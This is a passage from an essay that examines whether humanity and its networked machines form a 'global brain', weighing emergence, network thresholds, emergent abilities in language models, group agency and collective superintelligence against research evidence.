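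Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, had already defined the weaker notion more exactly. He calls a property weakly emergent if it can be derived from the facts about the parts, but only by simulation, which means working through the system's behaviour step by step. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life illustrates this. It is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off comes on if exactly three are. One pattern of five squares takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Nobody knows a way to find that number without running the game, even though the rules determine every step.

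In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Nora Berenstain argues that emergence requires more than the need for simulation. The system's large-scale states must also be compressible, meaning that a shorter description captures them. A jumble of flickering squares might be just as hard to predict but contain no pattern worth naming. In the Game of Life, a shape called a glider can be described briefly because it moves one square diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, anyone can predict that it will be 100 squares further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without tracking individual squares.

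Three of the four claims about the global brain require only weak emergence. Solving problems, solving them at a superhuman level and pursuing goals are all behaviours, and a system's behaviour follows from what its parts do. Schneider warns of "weakly emergent megasystems" that could form from different companies' AI services. People might not foresee or understand such a system, but its behaviour could in principle be explained. Weak emergence is also so common that even traffic jams have it, so showing that the network has weakly emergent properties does little to show that it is intelligent.

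Experiences are harder to classify as weakly or strongly emergent. Functionalists hold that a mental state's causal role defines it, in which case weak emergence would be enough here too. Chalmers instead regards consciousness as the one clear case of strong emergence, because he thinks someone who knew every physical fact about a brain still could not deduce what it is like to have it. In *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Jessica Wilson (2024) argues that at least some cases of consciousness are plausibly weakly emergent, which is compatible with physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical.

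If Chalmers is right, the comparison with brains is no longer convincing. The philosopher C. D. Broad explained why in 1925, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Emergent Properties*. For Broad, nobody could deduce an emergent property of a whole, even from complete knowledge of its parts in isolation or in wholes with a different structure. A planet of people with phones has a very different structure from a brain. If experience is emergent in Broad's sense, researchers could not deduce whether the planet has any, even from a finished neuroscience. They would need a separate law for networks of that kind and would have to discover it by observing the network itself, but there is no agreed way to observe a network's experiences.

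### A threshold that one can calculate

Adding connections to a network sometimes abruptly produces something new. Around 1960, the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi analysed networks whose nodes are linked at random and found a sharp threshold.

Suppose each pair among n people is linked with the same small probability p. The mean degree, or average number of links per person, is then c = (n − 1)p. A component is a set of people who can all reach one another by following links. Let S be the share of people in the largest component when n is very large.

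Newman derives S in a review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, and a close variant of his reasoning goes as follows. Pick one person, Ann. The chance that she is outside the largest component is 1 − S, and she is outside it exactly when none of her links leads into it. The chance that some other person both has a link to Ann and belongs to the largest component is pS, so the chance that this person does not connect her to it is 1 − pS. This has to hold for all n − 1 other people:

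1 − S = (1 − pS)^(n − 1)

Since p = c/(n − 1), the right-hand side gets closer and closer to e^(−cS) as n grows, where e is about 2.718. Therefore:

S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. As *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) explains, a second solution appears only if the right side rises faster than the left when S is close to 0. There, the left side has a slope of 1 and the right side has a slope of c, so the threshold is c = 1.

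| Average links per person (c) | Share in the largest component (S) | Out of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | about a hundred |
| 1 | 0 | a few million |
| 1.1 | 0.18 | 1.4 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | 0.80 | 6.4 billion |
| 3 | 0.94 | 7.5 billion |

When the average number of links per person rises from half a link to two, a world of small, scattered groups becomes one where four people in five can reach one another. In Newman's example, the world's population probably has no giant component if a link means that two people have talked within the last 60 seconds, but it certainly has one if a link means that they have ever talked.

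Online networks passed the threshold long ago. According to figures in the tutorial, Facebook had 721 million users and 68.7 billion friendships in 2011, an average of about 190 friends per user, and 99.91 per cent of users belonged to one component. The formula doesn't strictly apply to Facebook, because two friends of the same user are often friends with each other and a few users have thousands of friends, but such a large component is unsurprising when the average is so far above 1.

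The giant component is a real property of the whole network, and news or a virus can spread through most of a population only if one exists. But S measures only the share of people who could reach one another, not whether they send anything or whether anyone combines the messages into something worth knowing. Facebook's giant component would have existed even if no user had ever posted a word. A global brain would presumably need to be connected, so crossing the threshold removes one obstacle, but it produces connectivity, not thought. This connectivity isn't even weakly emergent by Bedau's standard, because a few lines of algebra can predict it without a simulation.

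### Sudden abilities in language models

AI researchers have argued about a similar inference since 2022, with much better evidence, because they can train the same kind of system at many sizes. Jason Wei and colleagues claimed that large language models acquire "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from those smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. This looks like what Mayer-Kress expected of a growing network.

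In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps result from how the answers are scored. As an invented example, suppose a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, its share of right answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. The all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

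Their explanation covers only some cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point to sharp transitions in models' internal workings and in continuous measures, which give credit for partial improvement. Chance also matters. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models of the same size from different random starting points and found that on some tasks the results fell into two groups, success and failure. The odds of success can change smoothly with size, but a researcher who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden breakthrough.

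The clearest case involves a component called an induction head. When a text contains the sequence A B C and later A B, this component finds the earlier occurrence and predicts C. According to Barez and colleagues, Catherine Olsson and her co-workers found in 2022 that induction heads form within a short stretch of training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier parts of a text. Olsson's team then changed the model's design so that the whole mechanism could form in a single layer. With this rearrangement and no extra layers, one-layer models acquired the ability, which they otherwise never do.

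Krakauer and colleagues object to the way AI researchers use the word "emergence". In other sciences, they argue, it requires more than a surprise or a jump in a score. It requires a new and shorter description that predicts what a system will do without its microscopic details, as fluid dynamics predicts a flow of water from properties such as pressure without following each molecule. They list five signs of emergence, of which at least some should be present:

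- a new organisation that arises as parts are added
- an abrupt change of phase
- compressed internal representations that the system uses
- new building blocks for encoding regularities
- the use of abilities from one task in others

Researchers have found suggestive but incomplete evidence of new qualities in language models. One possible example is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal picture of the board. A later study, however, described that picture as a large "bag of heuristics".

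Their distinction between two sources of order applies to the global brain. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts such as molecules produce complex order through simple interactions. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in order from a complex environment, as language models do from human writing. The more of the world's structure language already contains, the less remarkable it is that a model trained on language can reproduce that structure. The global network is an even clearer case of knowledge going in, because its members already have languages, educations and professions. It can produce a good article on kidney disease, for example, largely because some of the editors are doctors.

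Krakauer and colleagues accept stigmergy as an example of emergence, because researchers can state both the local act, leaving a chemical trace, and the global result, an efficient use of resources. But they deny that a collection of abilities amounts to intelligence, which they understand as solving many problems quickly with a few compact ideas. On their view, a calculator is capable but not intelligent. Their standard is stricter than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns performance alone. A network that outdid every human expert by brute force would be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition, but Krakauer and colleagues would not consider it intelligent.

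Throughout this dispute, researchers have used "emergent" to label what they were trying to explain. They have explained it by the scoring rule, the random starting point or a mechanism inside the model.

### What a good emergence argument would have to supply

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, defines emergence as a statement about a sequence of models and a specified observable. A proponent of the global brain could apply this definition by comparing networks of increasing size, speed or density and measuring something less vague than "mind", such as the share of problems they solve that none of their members can solve alone.

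The proponent would then need a local mechanism, and a calculation or simulation showing that it produces the measured quality above some threshold. That threshold would have to come from the mechanism, as c = 1 comes from the equation for random networks, because a value borrowed from a count of neurons proves nothing. The proponent would also have to separate the effect of the connections from the effect of the people. One way would be to give the same people, with the same knowledge, different patterns of connection, much as Olsson's team changed a model's design without adding layers.

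An argument of this kind could support the claims about problem-solving, superintelligence or agency. To support the claim about experiences, it would also have to give a reason to believe that a network with the measured quality feels anything. Neither the number of parts nor the density of their links is such a reason.

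## Whether humanity and its machines form a single agent

A network of people could solve problems that none of them can solve alone and still not be an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit treat an agent as a system that acts on its beliefs about its surroundings to achieve its goals. An agent can be very simple, like one of the book's examples, a small robot that finds cylinders lying on their side and stands them up. A pond's plants, frogs and insects depend on one another, but the pond is not an agent because no single set of beliefs and goals guides it as a whole.

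Theorists disagree about whether society passes a test of this kind. Turchin thought of it as a superorganism in the making. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, thought that control requires a goal, a sensor, a comparison between the two and a means of acting, and that no system above the individual person has all of these. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell took a middle position. *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) defines social control as anything that makes people act more for their group's benefit than they otherwise would, including gossip and taxes. But a group can restrain its members without having any goal of its own, so a society could have much social control in this sense and still fail Powers's test.

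### From single cells to animals

Separate agents have combined into one before, in the steps that Turchin called metasystem transitions. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry studied similar events in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), including the origin of chromosomes, multicellular organisms and insect colonies. They noticed that in most of them, things that could once reproduce on their own could afterwards reproduce only as part of a larger whole.

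An animal's cells descend from free-living ones, which probably began forming bodies by staying together after they divided. Some cells later specialised as eggs and sperm, while the rest became skin, muscle or nerve and could no longer found new organisms. The body cells could still help spread their genes, because an animal grows from one fertilised egg and its eggs and sperm therefore carry copies of the genes in its muscles. Neighbouring cells also signal to each other when to divide and when to stop. Natural selection maintained these signals because animals with badly coordinated cells left fewer offspring.

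Cells join together much more easily than they specialise. Heylighen and Campbell cite the biologist Leo Buss, who counted 23 groups of single-celled organisms and found that 17 had many-celled members. Only three, the plants, fungi and animals, had evolved specialised cells in more than a handful of species. If societies are at all similar, connecting everyone online was easier than getting them to specialise.

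In Noema's *From Biosphere To Technosphere*, the physicist Sara Walker describes AI and planet-wide computation as the next major transition. That transition has not happened yet, judging by Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's pattern. People rely on society for food and medicine, but they still have their own children rather than leaving reproduction to a small caste.

### Free riders and the pressure to conform

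Suppose ten people each have €10 that they can put into a fund. The money triples and is divided equally among all ten, including anyone who did not pay. If everybody pays, each ends up with €30. If one person refuses, the fund grows to 9 × €10 × 3 = €270, so the nine who paid get €27 each, while the free rider has €37, including the €10 they kept. If all ten refuse, each has only the original €10. The same problem arises in evolution, with offspring in place of euros. A group of cooperators does well, but a free rider inside it does even better, so its descendants gradually take over.

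Ant colonies largely avoid competition among their members because the workers are sterile and can pass on their genes only by helping the queen. When a beehive loses its queen, workers start trying to reproduce and the competition returns. People compete like this all the time, which is why Heylighen and Campbell call humans "profoundly ambivalent" social animals.

Their solution relies on culture. People tend to adopt the majority view around them, which the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson call conformist transmission. Suppose every newcomer to a group asks three members at random and adopts the view that most of them hold. If a share p of the group believes in paying into the fund, a newcomer will do so too with probability 3p² − 2p³. A majority of 60 per cent then grows to 65, 72, 80, 90 and 97 per cent over five generations. If only 40 per cent believe in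 paying at the start, their share falls to 3 per cent over the same five generations.

Conformity therefore makes each group uniform and exaggerates the differences between groups. It does not favour cooperation by itself, since a group that starts with a majority of free riders ends up with almost no cooperators. Cooperation is supposed to spread through competition between groups, as groups whose customs promote it prosper and replace the others.

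The Australian evolutionist John Stewart proposed a more general solution, which Heylighen illustrates with a warlord. The warlord seizes a community to exploit it, but a rich community can support a stronger army than a poor one. To keep rival warlords away, he has to protect his subjects from attack, settle their quarrels and punish free riders. Warlords who fail to do this lose their territory to those who succeed. Stewart calls anything that controls a group in this way a manager, whether it is a person or a shared custom.

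Both solutions depend on rivals, so they weaken as the group grows to include everyone. A worldwide culture could settle on a harmful custom as easily as on a good one, and no other culture would be left to replace it. A world ruler would still profit from productive subjects, but would also profit from taking more of what they produce, with no better-run neighbour to fear. Heylighen and Campbell recognise much of this. They doubt Turchin's forecast of a world government because they see no "obvious node of selection" at the world level, meaning no point at which whole worlds survive or fail. They also report that scholars most often explain solidarity within a group by an outside threat, and humanity as a whole has no outsiders.

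Heylighen was more hopeful in his later historical review, where he expected cooperation to spread to larger groups as communication did. He reasoned that a free rider is usually a minority of one and gives in to everyone else. This works in a village, but someone the whole village disapproves of can go online and find thousands of people who agree with them. Conformity within that new group then strengthens the view that the village would have suppressed.

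### A planet without rivals or offspring

Richard Dawkins raised a related objection in 1982 against the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things regulate the Earth's conditions in ways that keep it habitable. Natural selection needs a population whose members differ and pass their differences on to offspring. There is only one Earth, and it has no offspring, so selection among planets cannot have adjusted its parts to work together. The objection applies equally to a planet-wide superorganism.

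Heylighen (2007) argues in *The Global Superorganism* that an organism need not reproduce. He defines life by autopoiesis, or self-production, in which a network of processes constantly makes its own components. Global society meets this definition because people and machines make more people and machines. He adds that nobody would call a childless aunt dead. The comparison doesn't answer Dawkins's objection, since the aunt's organs work together because she descends from a very long line of ancestors who reproduced, whereas global society has no ancestors of its own kind.

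Heylighen's better reply is that the parts of a society adapt to one another. A supplier that serves its customers badly loses them, and someone will find a use for what others throw away, as when a company extracts medicinal substances from the grape seeds left over from winemaking. He calls this network selection and says it needs no rival planet. It explains a great deal about how world trade became so efficient. But parts that adapt to each other can still harm the whole, as Heylighen and Campbell had shown with the trees in a forest. Each tree grows taller to escape its neighbours' shade, and they end up with no more light than before but are easier for the wind to blow down. Companies that pollute are in a similar position. Heylighen accepts that markets neglect pollution and that a government has to correct them, but no government has authority over the whole planet.

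Another argument for Gaia, made in 2018 by the Earth scientist Tim Lenton and his colleagues, is that a single planet can go through one unstable arrangement after another, each soon collapsing, until it reaches one that lasts. Global society might improve in this way too, but it would have to survive several collapses first.

The objection only rules out natural selection as a way of becoming an agent. People founded companies and parliaments on purpose, and they could found a world government too. But somebody would have to do it, which weakens Heylighen's prediction that a global brain must evolve whether people want it or not.

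### How the superorganism is supposed to control itself

Heylighen goes further than the old comparison between roads and blood vessels. He takes a list of functions from the systems theorist James Grier Miller and identifies what performs each one in society. In his model, reporters and scientists act as society's senses, experts and public opinion interpret what they find, and libraries serve as memory. Governments, markets and voters make decisions, and executives and machines carry them out. The internet is increasingly taking over the storage and transmission of information.

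He says the question is whether it is useful to model society "as if it were an organism", not whether it strictly is one. He thinks society is, strictly speaking, more like a sponge, whose cells can survive alone or together. Ronfeldt notes that most superorganism theorists make a similar qualification. But a useful comparison does not establish agency, just as sailors finding it useful to talk about what the sea wants does not show that the sea has plans.

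The market is Heylighen's main evidence that society controls itself without a ruler. He treats it as a control system in Powers's sense, whose goal is to make supply match demand. If a product becomes scarce, its price rises and producers make more of it, much as a thermostat turns up the heating when a room gets cold. Powers's definition also requires amplification, so a small error must trigger a large correction. Heylighen wrote in 2007 that markets meet this requirement, but in 1995 he and Campbell had written that a market's response tends to be smaller than the disturbance that caused it, and that the market has no fixed target to return to.

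The earlier description fits the evidence better. In Heylighen's model, the price measures the gap between supply and demand. In 2008 the price of oil fell from over $140 a barrel to under $40 within six months, and a heating system with errors that large would be faulty. Markets coordinate millions of people, but errors on this scale make them weak evidence for a single agent with a goal.

### Whether the model justifies totalitarian rule

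If people are like cells, a ruler might claim the right to sacrifice some of them for the good of the body. Heylighen replies that a good organism is nothing like a dictatorship. He cites the cybernetician Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which states that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are different disturbances to deal with. No central office can match the variety of a whole society, so it should let the parts make most decisions themselves. The Soviet economy failed partly because its planners gave orders without enough feedback about the results, and could not work out how many shoes people needed. Heylighen adds that shared rules often increase freedom. For example, drivers can travel much further when they all keep to one side of the road. Ronfeldt rejects the superorganism model but welcomes this clarification.

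Heylighen shows that tyranny is inefficient, but his argument supports less freedom than he suggests. His example of autonomy is a hospital that tells an outside cleaning company which rooms must be clean and lets the company decide how to clean them. A regime could give its factory managers the same freedom over their methods and still imprison anyone who questioned its aims. In his model, the police, courts and army are also society's immune system, and they deal with internal "renegades" such as criminals and terrorists as the body deals with cancer cells. In practice, a government would decide who the renegades are, and dictators have often described their critics as a disease.

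An experiment that Heylighen and Campbell discuss gives another reason for concern. In the 1950s, researchers gave each of five people a few playing cards and asked the group to find the best poker hand. Groups did best when all messages passed through one central person, even if that person was the least able of the five. Groups in which everyone could talk to everyone came second, and with practice they also tended to send messages through one person. Heylighen and Campbell don't claim that the task is typical, but they suggest that a coordinator is so useful that a group can benefit on balance even from one who exploits it. A more integrated world might therefore create more demand for a powerful centre, although Heylighen expected hierarchies to flatten.

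He also relied on what he saw as a continuing trend towards freedom and democracy. According to the American organisation Freedom House, more countries lost freedom than gained it in every year from 2006 to 2024, while internet use spread to most of the world's people.

### Planetary intelligence and the noosphere

In 2022 Walker and two colleagues, the astrophysicist Adam Frank and the planetary scientist David Grinspoon, asked whether a planet as a whole could be intelligent. By planetary intelligence they mean collective knowledge that operates on the scale of a planet and forms part of how its air, water and living things interact. They describe four stages:

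1. Life exists but has little effect on the planet.
2. Life changes the atmosphere and may help to keep conditions stable, as it has on Earth for hundreds of millions of years.
3. A technological civilisation changes the planet without intending to.
4. The civilisation deliberately manages its effects so that it and the rest of life can last.

They place the Earth at the third stage but rate it as less intelligent than it was at the second, because industry undermines the conditions it depends on. Like Heylighen, they use autopoiesis as a criterion, but he finds that global society already maintains itself and they find that it doesn't yet. The climate record supports them. Heylighen does allow for degrees of self-production, and he notes that society depends heavily on fossil fuels, which it cannot make.

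Frank and his colleagues offer the rescue of the ozone layer as an early sign of planetary intelligence. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the layer. They also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which discouraged free riding. This cooperation was global and required no competition between planets. But separate governments made the decisions, as Frank and his colleagues acknowledge, so the treaty shows that many agents can solve a global problem without forming a single agent.

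*What is the noosphere?* (Vidal, 2024) helpfully distinguishes two meanings of the word, a planetary superorganism and a sphere of mind that stores, processes and spreads information. The internet clearly contributes to a noosphere in the second sense, but this is not evidence for a superorganism. Vidal nevertheless presents the noosphere as a major evolutionary transition, alongside the origin of life and of many-celled organisms. He also suggests applying design principles for cooperation to nation-states. That is sensible advice because states still have to learn to cooperate, whereas the cells of an animal already do so without advice.

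### Three voters and an inconsistent group

Even a group of willing cooperators may fail to be an agent, because its members' views may not combine into a set of beliefs that anyone could act on. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Suppose three editors of an online encyclopaedia must decide whether to keep an article. They all agree that an article should stay if its subject is important and its sources are reliable, and should be deleted otherwise.

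| | Is the subject important? | Are the sources reliable? | Should the article stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carl | Yes | No | No |
| Dina | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each editor is consistent, but the majority contradicts itself by holding that the subject is important and the sources are reliable, and also that the article should be deleted even though it passes both tests. No editor made a mistake, and more discussion or a faster connection won't necessarily resolve the contradiction.

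In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent views from members, gives all members equal weight, and decides every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition. When the propositions are linked as they are here, no such procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements. To guarantee consistency, a group must drop one of these conditions or leave some propositions undecided.

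Most groups keep their judgments consistent by treating some propositions differently from others. The editors could vote on importance and reliability and let the rule decide whether the article stays. It would then stay, though two of the three editors want it to go. Or they could vote only on whether it stays. It would then go, but the group could not say which test it had failed and would have no precedent for the next case. The editors could also take a trial vote, notice the contradiction and reconsider one of their answers. List and Pettit conclude that a group with such a procedure can be an agent in its own right, because its beliefs no longer simply match the majority view on each question. Such a group could meet their conditions for agency without having any experiences.

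A group's goals can also be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose Bea would spend a budget on schools first, then roads, then parks. Carl prefers roads, then parks, then schools, and Dina prefers parks, then schools, then roads. Two of the three prefer schools to roads, two prefer roads to parks, and two prefer parks to schools, so the group has no first choice. Prices don't remove the difficulty, because economists proved in the 1970s that the combined demand of perfectly rational consumers need not resemble that of any single rational consumer. When Heylighen says that the network's goals are simply those of the public, he assumes that the public's goals are consistent.

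### Whether the internet restores consistency

Some parts of the internet have procedures for maintaining consistency. After a debate about deleting a Wikipedia article, an administrator is supposed to weigh the arguments against the site's policies, not just count votes. The domain name system ensures that two owners can't hold the same web address. The computers that run Bitcoin follow rules that lead them to agree on one record of who paid whom. Each procedure covers only a narrow set of records or decisions, not what the world as a whole believes or wants.

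The internet as a whole has no such procedure. It holds claims that vaccines save lives and claims that they are a plot, and nobody has to withdraw either. A search engine may rank one above the other, but that commits no one to acting on the higher-ranked claim. Such contradictions would matter little if the network were only a memory, like a library, but they matter if it is supposed to be an agent, because an agent has to settle on one view before it acts. The same global network finances both coal-fired power stations and the machines that remove their carbon from the air, and no one has the job of choosing between them.

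Governments and companies do have people with that job. A cabinet can overrule two ministries whose plans conflict, and a court can strike down a law that contradicts the constitution. By List and Pettit's standard, many of these organisations are agents, and the internet helps them coordinate their members. The closest global equivalent is the United Nations Security Council, which can bind every member state, but any of its five permanent members can veto any substantive decision. AI agents that coordinate with one another might one day settle such conflicts faster than diplomats, but they would first need an agreed procedure for deciding whose goals to follow.

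## Whether people linked by computers become superintelligent

A network can be superintelligent even if its members have unresolved conflicts, because Bostrom's definition concerns only how well an intellect performs. A company can design aircraft better than any of its employees could alone, even while its departments quarrel.

The mathematician Vernor Vinge, who popularised the singularity, made the best-known forecast that a superintelligence might arise from a network. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists several routes to superhuman intelligence, including AI and the possibility that large computer networks and their users might "wake up" as a superhuman entity. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

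Vinge treated networks as a form of intelligence amplification, which improves human thinking instead of replacing it. He expected this to be easier than AI because people already have the abilities that are hardest to engineer. His main example was Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought the computers of the time would have broken down under their own complexity without the help administrators got from Usenet's "group mind". Usenet is a good example of people solving problems together, but it doesn't show what waking up would add. The only mechanism Vinge offered was more connections, storage and speed.

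Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats networks and organisations as one of several paths to superintelligence, alongside AI and biological enhancement. In a passage that organism.earth quotes, he asks whether the internet could become "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect". He argues that many people could spend years improving search, data formats and software agents until the web lacked only one ingredient for superintelligence, in reply to the objection that something so hard to build on purpose is unlikely to appear by accident. But he concedes that this scenario merges with the AI path. He expects less from networks of people, which he thinks would mostly help humanity get gradually better at solving problems.

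### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general domains.
- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

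Vinge had already questioned the value of speed alone. He doubted that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

A global brain that includes people could be a collective superintelligence. People read and type too slowly for it to be a speed superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a collective could in principle become so tightly integrated that it formed a single mind of higher quality, but the links between people carry little information. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits a second, whereas some 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a brain. Turchin hoped to connect nervous systems directly. Bostrom doubts that this would help much, because each brain stores concepts in its own way, so something would have to translate between brains, as language already does.

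Whether humanity is already a collective superintelligence depends on what it is compared with. No single person could design, build and fly an airliner, so humanity far exceeds an individual at many tasks. In a talk announced in the Berkman Klein Center's *How to be the Superintelligence You’ve Been Waiting For*, the economist Glen Weyl goes further, calling religions, corporations, markets and democracies the real superintelligences. But Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence compares a system with the best that exists now, including companies and humanity itself. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* therefore calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, one participant complains that such a moving threshold is hard to use. The threshold does, however,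 prevent proponents from citing what people have done together for centuries as proof.

To illustrate the higher standard, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Einstein's rank, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such scientists alive at once. He says a 50 per cent increase in the world's population would fall far short of creating a collective superintelligence. About two billion people are still offline, and connecting them all would increase the number of internet users by only about a third.

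Even MegaEarth might disappoint, since discoveries don't increase in proportion to researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This may be because the easy discoveries have already been made, in which case better communication would help only a little. But researchers' attention is also limited. In 2021, Johan Chu and James Evans examined 90 million scientific papers and found that in large fields, citations go mostly to papers that are already famous, so new ideas struggle to get noticed. A network that directed attention better could help, though it isn't clear that the present internet has done so.

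### Whether groups have a general intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups. They divided 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, negotiations, brainstorming tasks and moral decisions.

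Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor explained over 40 per cent of the variation in performance. This factor correlated only weakly with the intelligence of the average member (0.15) and of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and lower if a few people did most of the talking.

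Other psychologists dispute this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people in 2017 and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, while turn-taking had no detectable effect. In the same year Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from the original study and several later ones. They doubted that the data supported a general factor, partly because a few groups that made little effort on any task could make one seem to exist.

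The largest analysis favours a general factor, though Woolley co-wrote it. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found that the way a group worked together predicted its score best, followed by its members' individual skill. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) uses a dataset of the same size. It divides the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning, and acknowledges an "ongoing debate" about the factor's components.

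Even if Woolley's side is right, this gives the global-brain hypothesis only a little support. A general factor means that some groups consistently do better than others, which doesn't show that any group does better than its best member. The groups in the 2010 study also had at most five members. The results do support one objection to the argument from scale, that how people work together matters as well as how many there are.

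### A chess game and two problems in mathematics

Much larger groups have sometimes done well online. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They had a day to discuss each move in a forum and vote on it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but the position was roughly level for much of the game, and he said he had never put so much effort into a single game.

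Most of the voters were ordinary players, so voting alone would not have achieved this. Four young experts advised them. One, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, worked through the forum's best analysis and published recommendations that the voters usually followed. Near the end, her advice on one move appeared too late, and the majority chose a move that hastened their defeat. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had beaten an online "World" team in 32 moves in 1996. That team had no official advisers and only minutes for each move. Both teams used the internet, but Kasparov's opponents also had more time and a way to recognise good ideas.

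Mathematics allows a stricter test, since people can check a proof. In 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers began an experiment he called the Polymath project. He invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns unavoidable lines in many-dimensional versions of noughts and crosses. After 37 days and about 800 substantive comments from 27 people, he announced that they had probably succeeded, and he was right.

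A later Polymath project shows more clearly what a group adds. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known mathematician working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by no more than 70 million. A group organised by Terence Tao improved each step of Zhang's proof and within months cut the figure to 4,680. Then James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, reduced it to 600 with a different method. Tao had independently found much the same method. The group combined it with their own work and reached 246.

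This fits Bostrom's view that collectives excel at problems people can divide into parts and check separately. He expected them to do worse at problems that demand a new way of thinking, and doubted that an office full of hack writers could produce *In Search of Lost Time*. Zhang and Maynard made their breakthroughs individually, although both drew on earlier mathematicians' work. Online discussion then helped others improve those results quickly.

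### People combined with machines

In 1993 Vinge also suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, to see whether they could do better than either alone. For a while they could. In 2005 two American amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament that grandmasters with computers had also entered, apparently because the amateurs were better at managing their programs. But chess programs kept improving, and a person who overrules one today is more likely to make the move worse than better.

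In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found a similar pattern outside chess when they combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did relatively better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions.

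Most of those AI systems are now obsolete, so the averages are mainly of historical interest. Whether the person or the AI starts out better matters more now, because AI has overtaken people at more tasks. In a trial with 1,298 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well the public used chatbots. Given descriptions of medical cases, the language models alone named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, and no more often than people who used their usual sources. Some left out important symptoms, and others overlooked a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and better ones might prompt people for the missing details, but the person would still have to recognise the right answer.

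Results have been better in creative work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas. Proposals from pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than those from individuals without AI. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 above the same baseline, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 above it. A second person therefore added very little to the average score once AI was available, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce one of the very best proposals.

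These results complicate the idea of a superintelligence made of people and machines together. In the discussion below *SRG 4*, another guide to Bostrom's book, one participant proposed that organisations could become superintelligent by adding ever better AI. Someone replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. If so, people might be part of the global brain without contributing much to its intelligence.

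Rosenberg (2025), in *Collective Superintelligence*, is more optimistic. He claims that groups of potentially unlimited size could, through live conversation, significantly exceed the abilities of all their members. He heads Unanimous AI, whose software divides a crowd into small discussion groups and uses AI agents to carry points between them.

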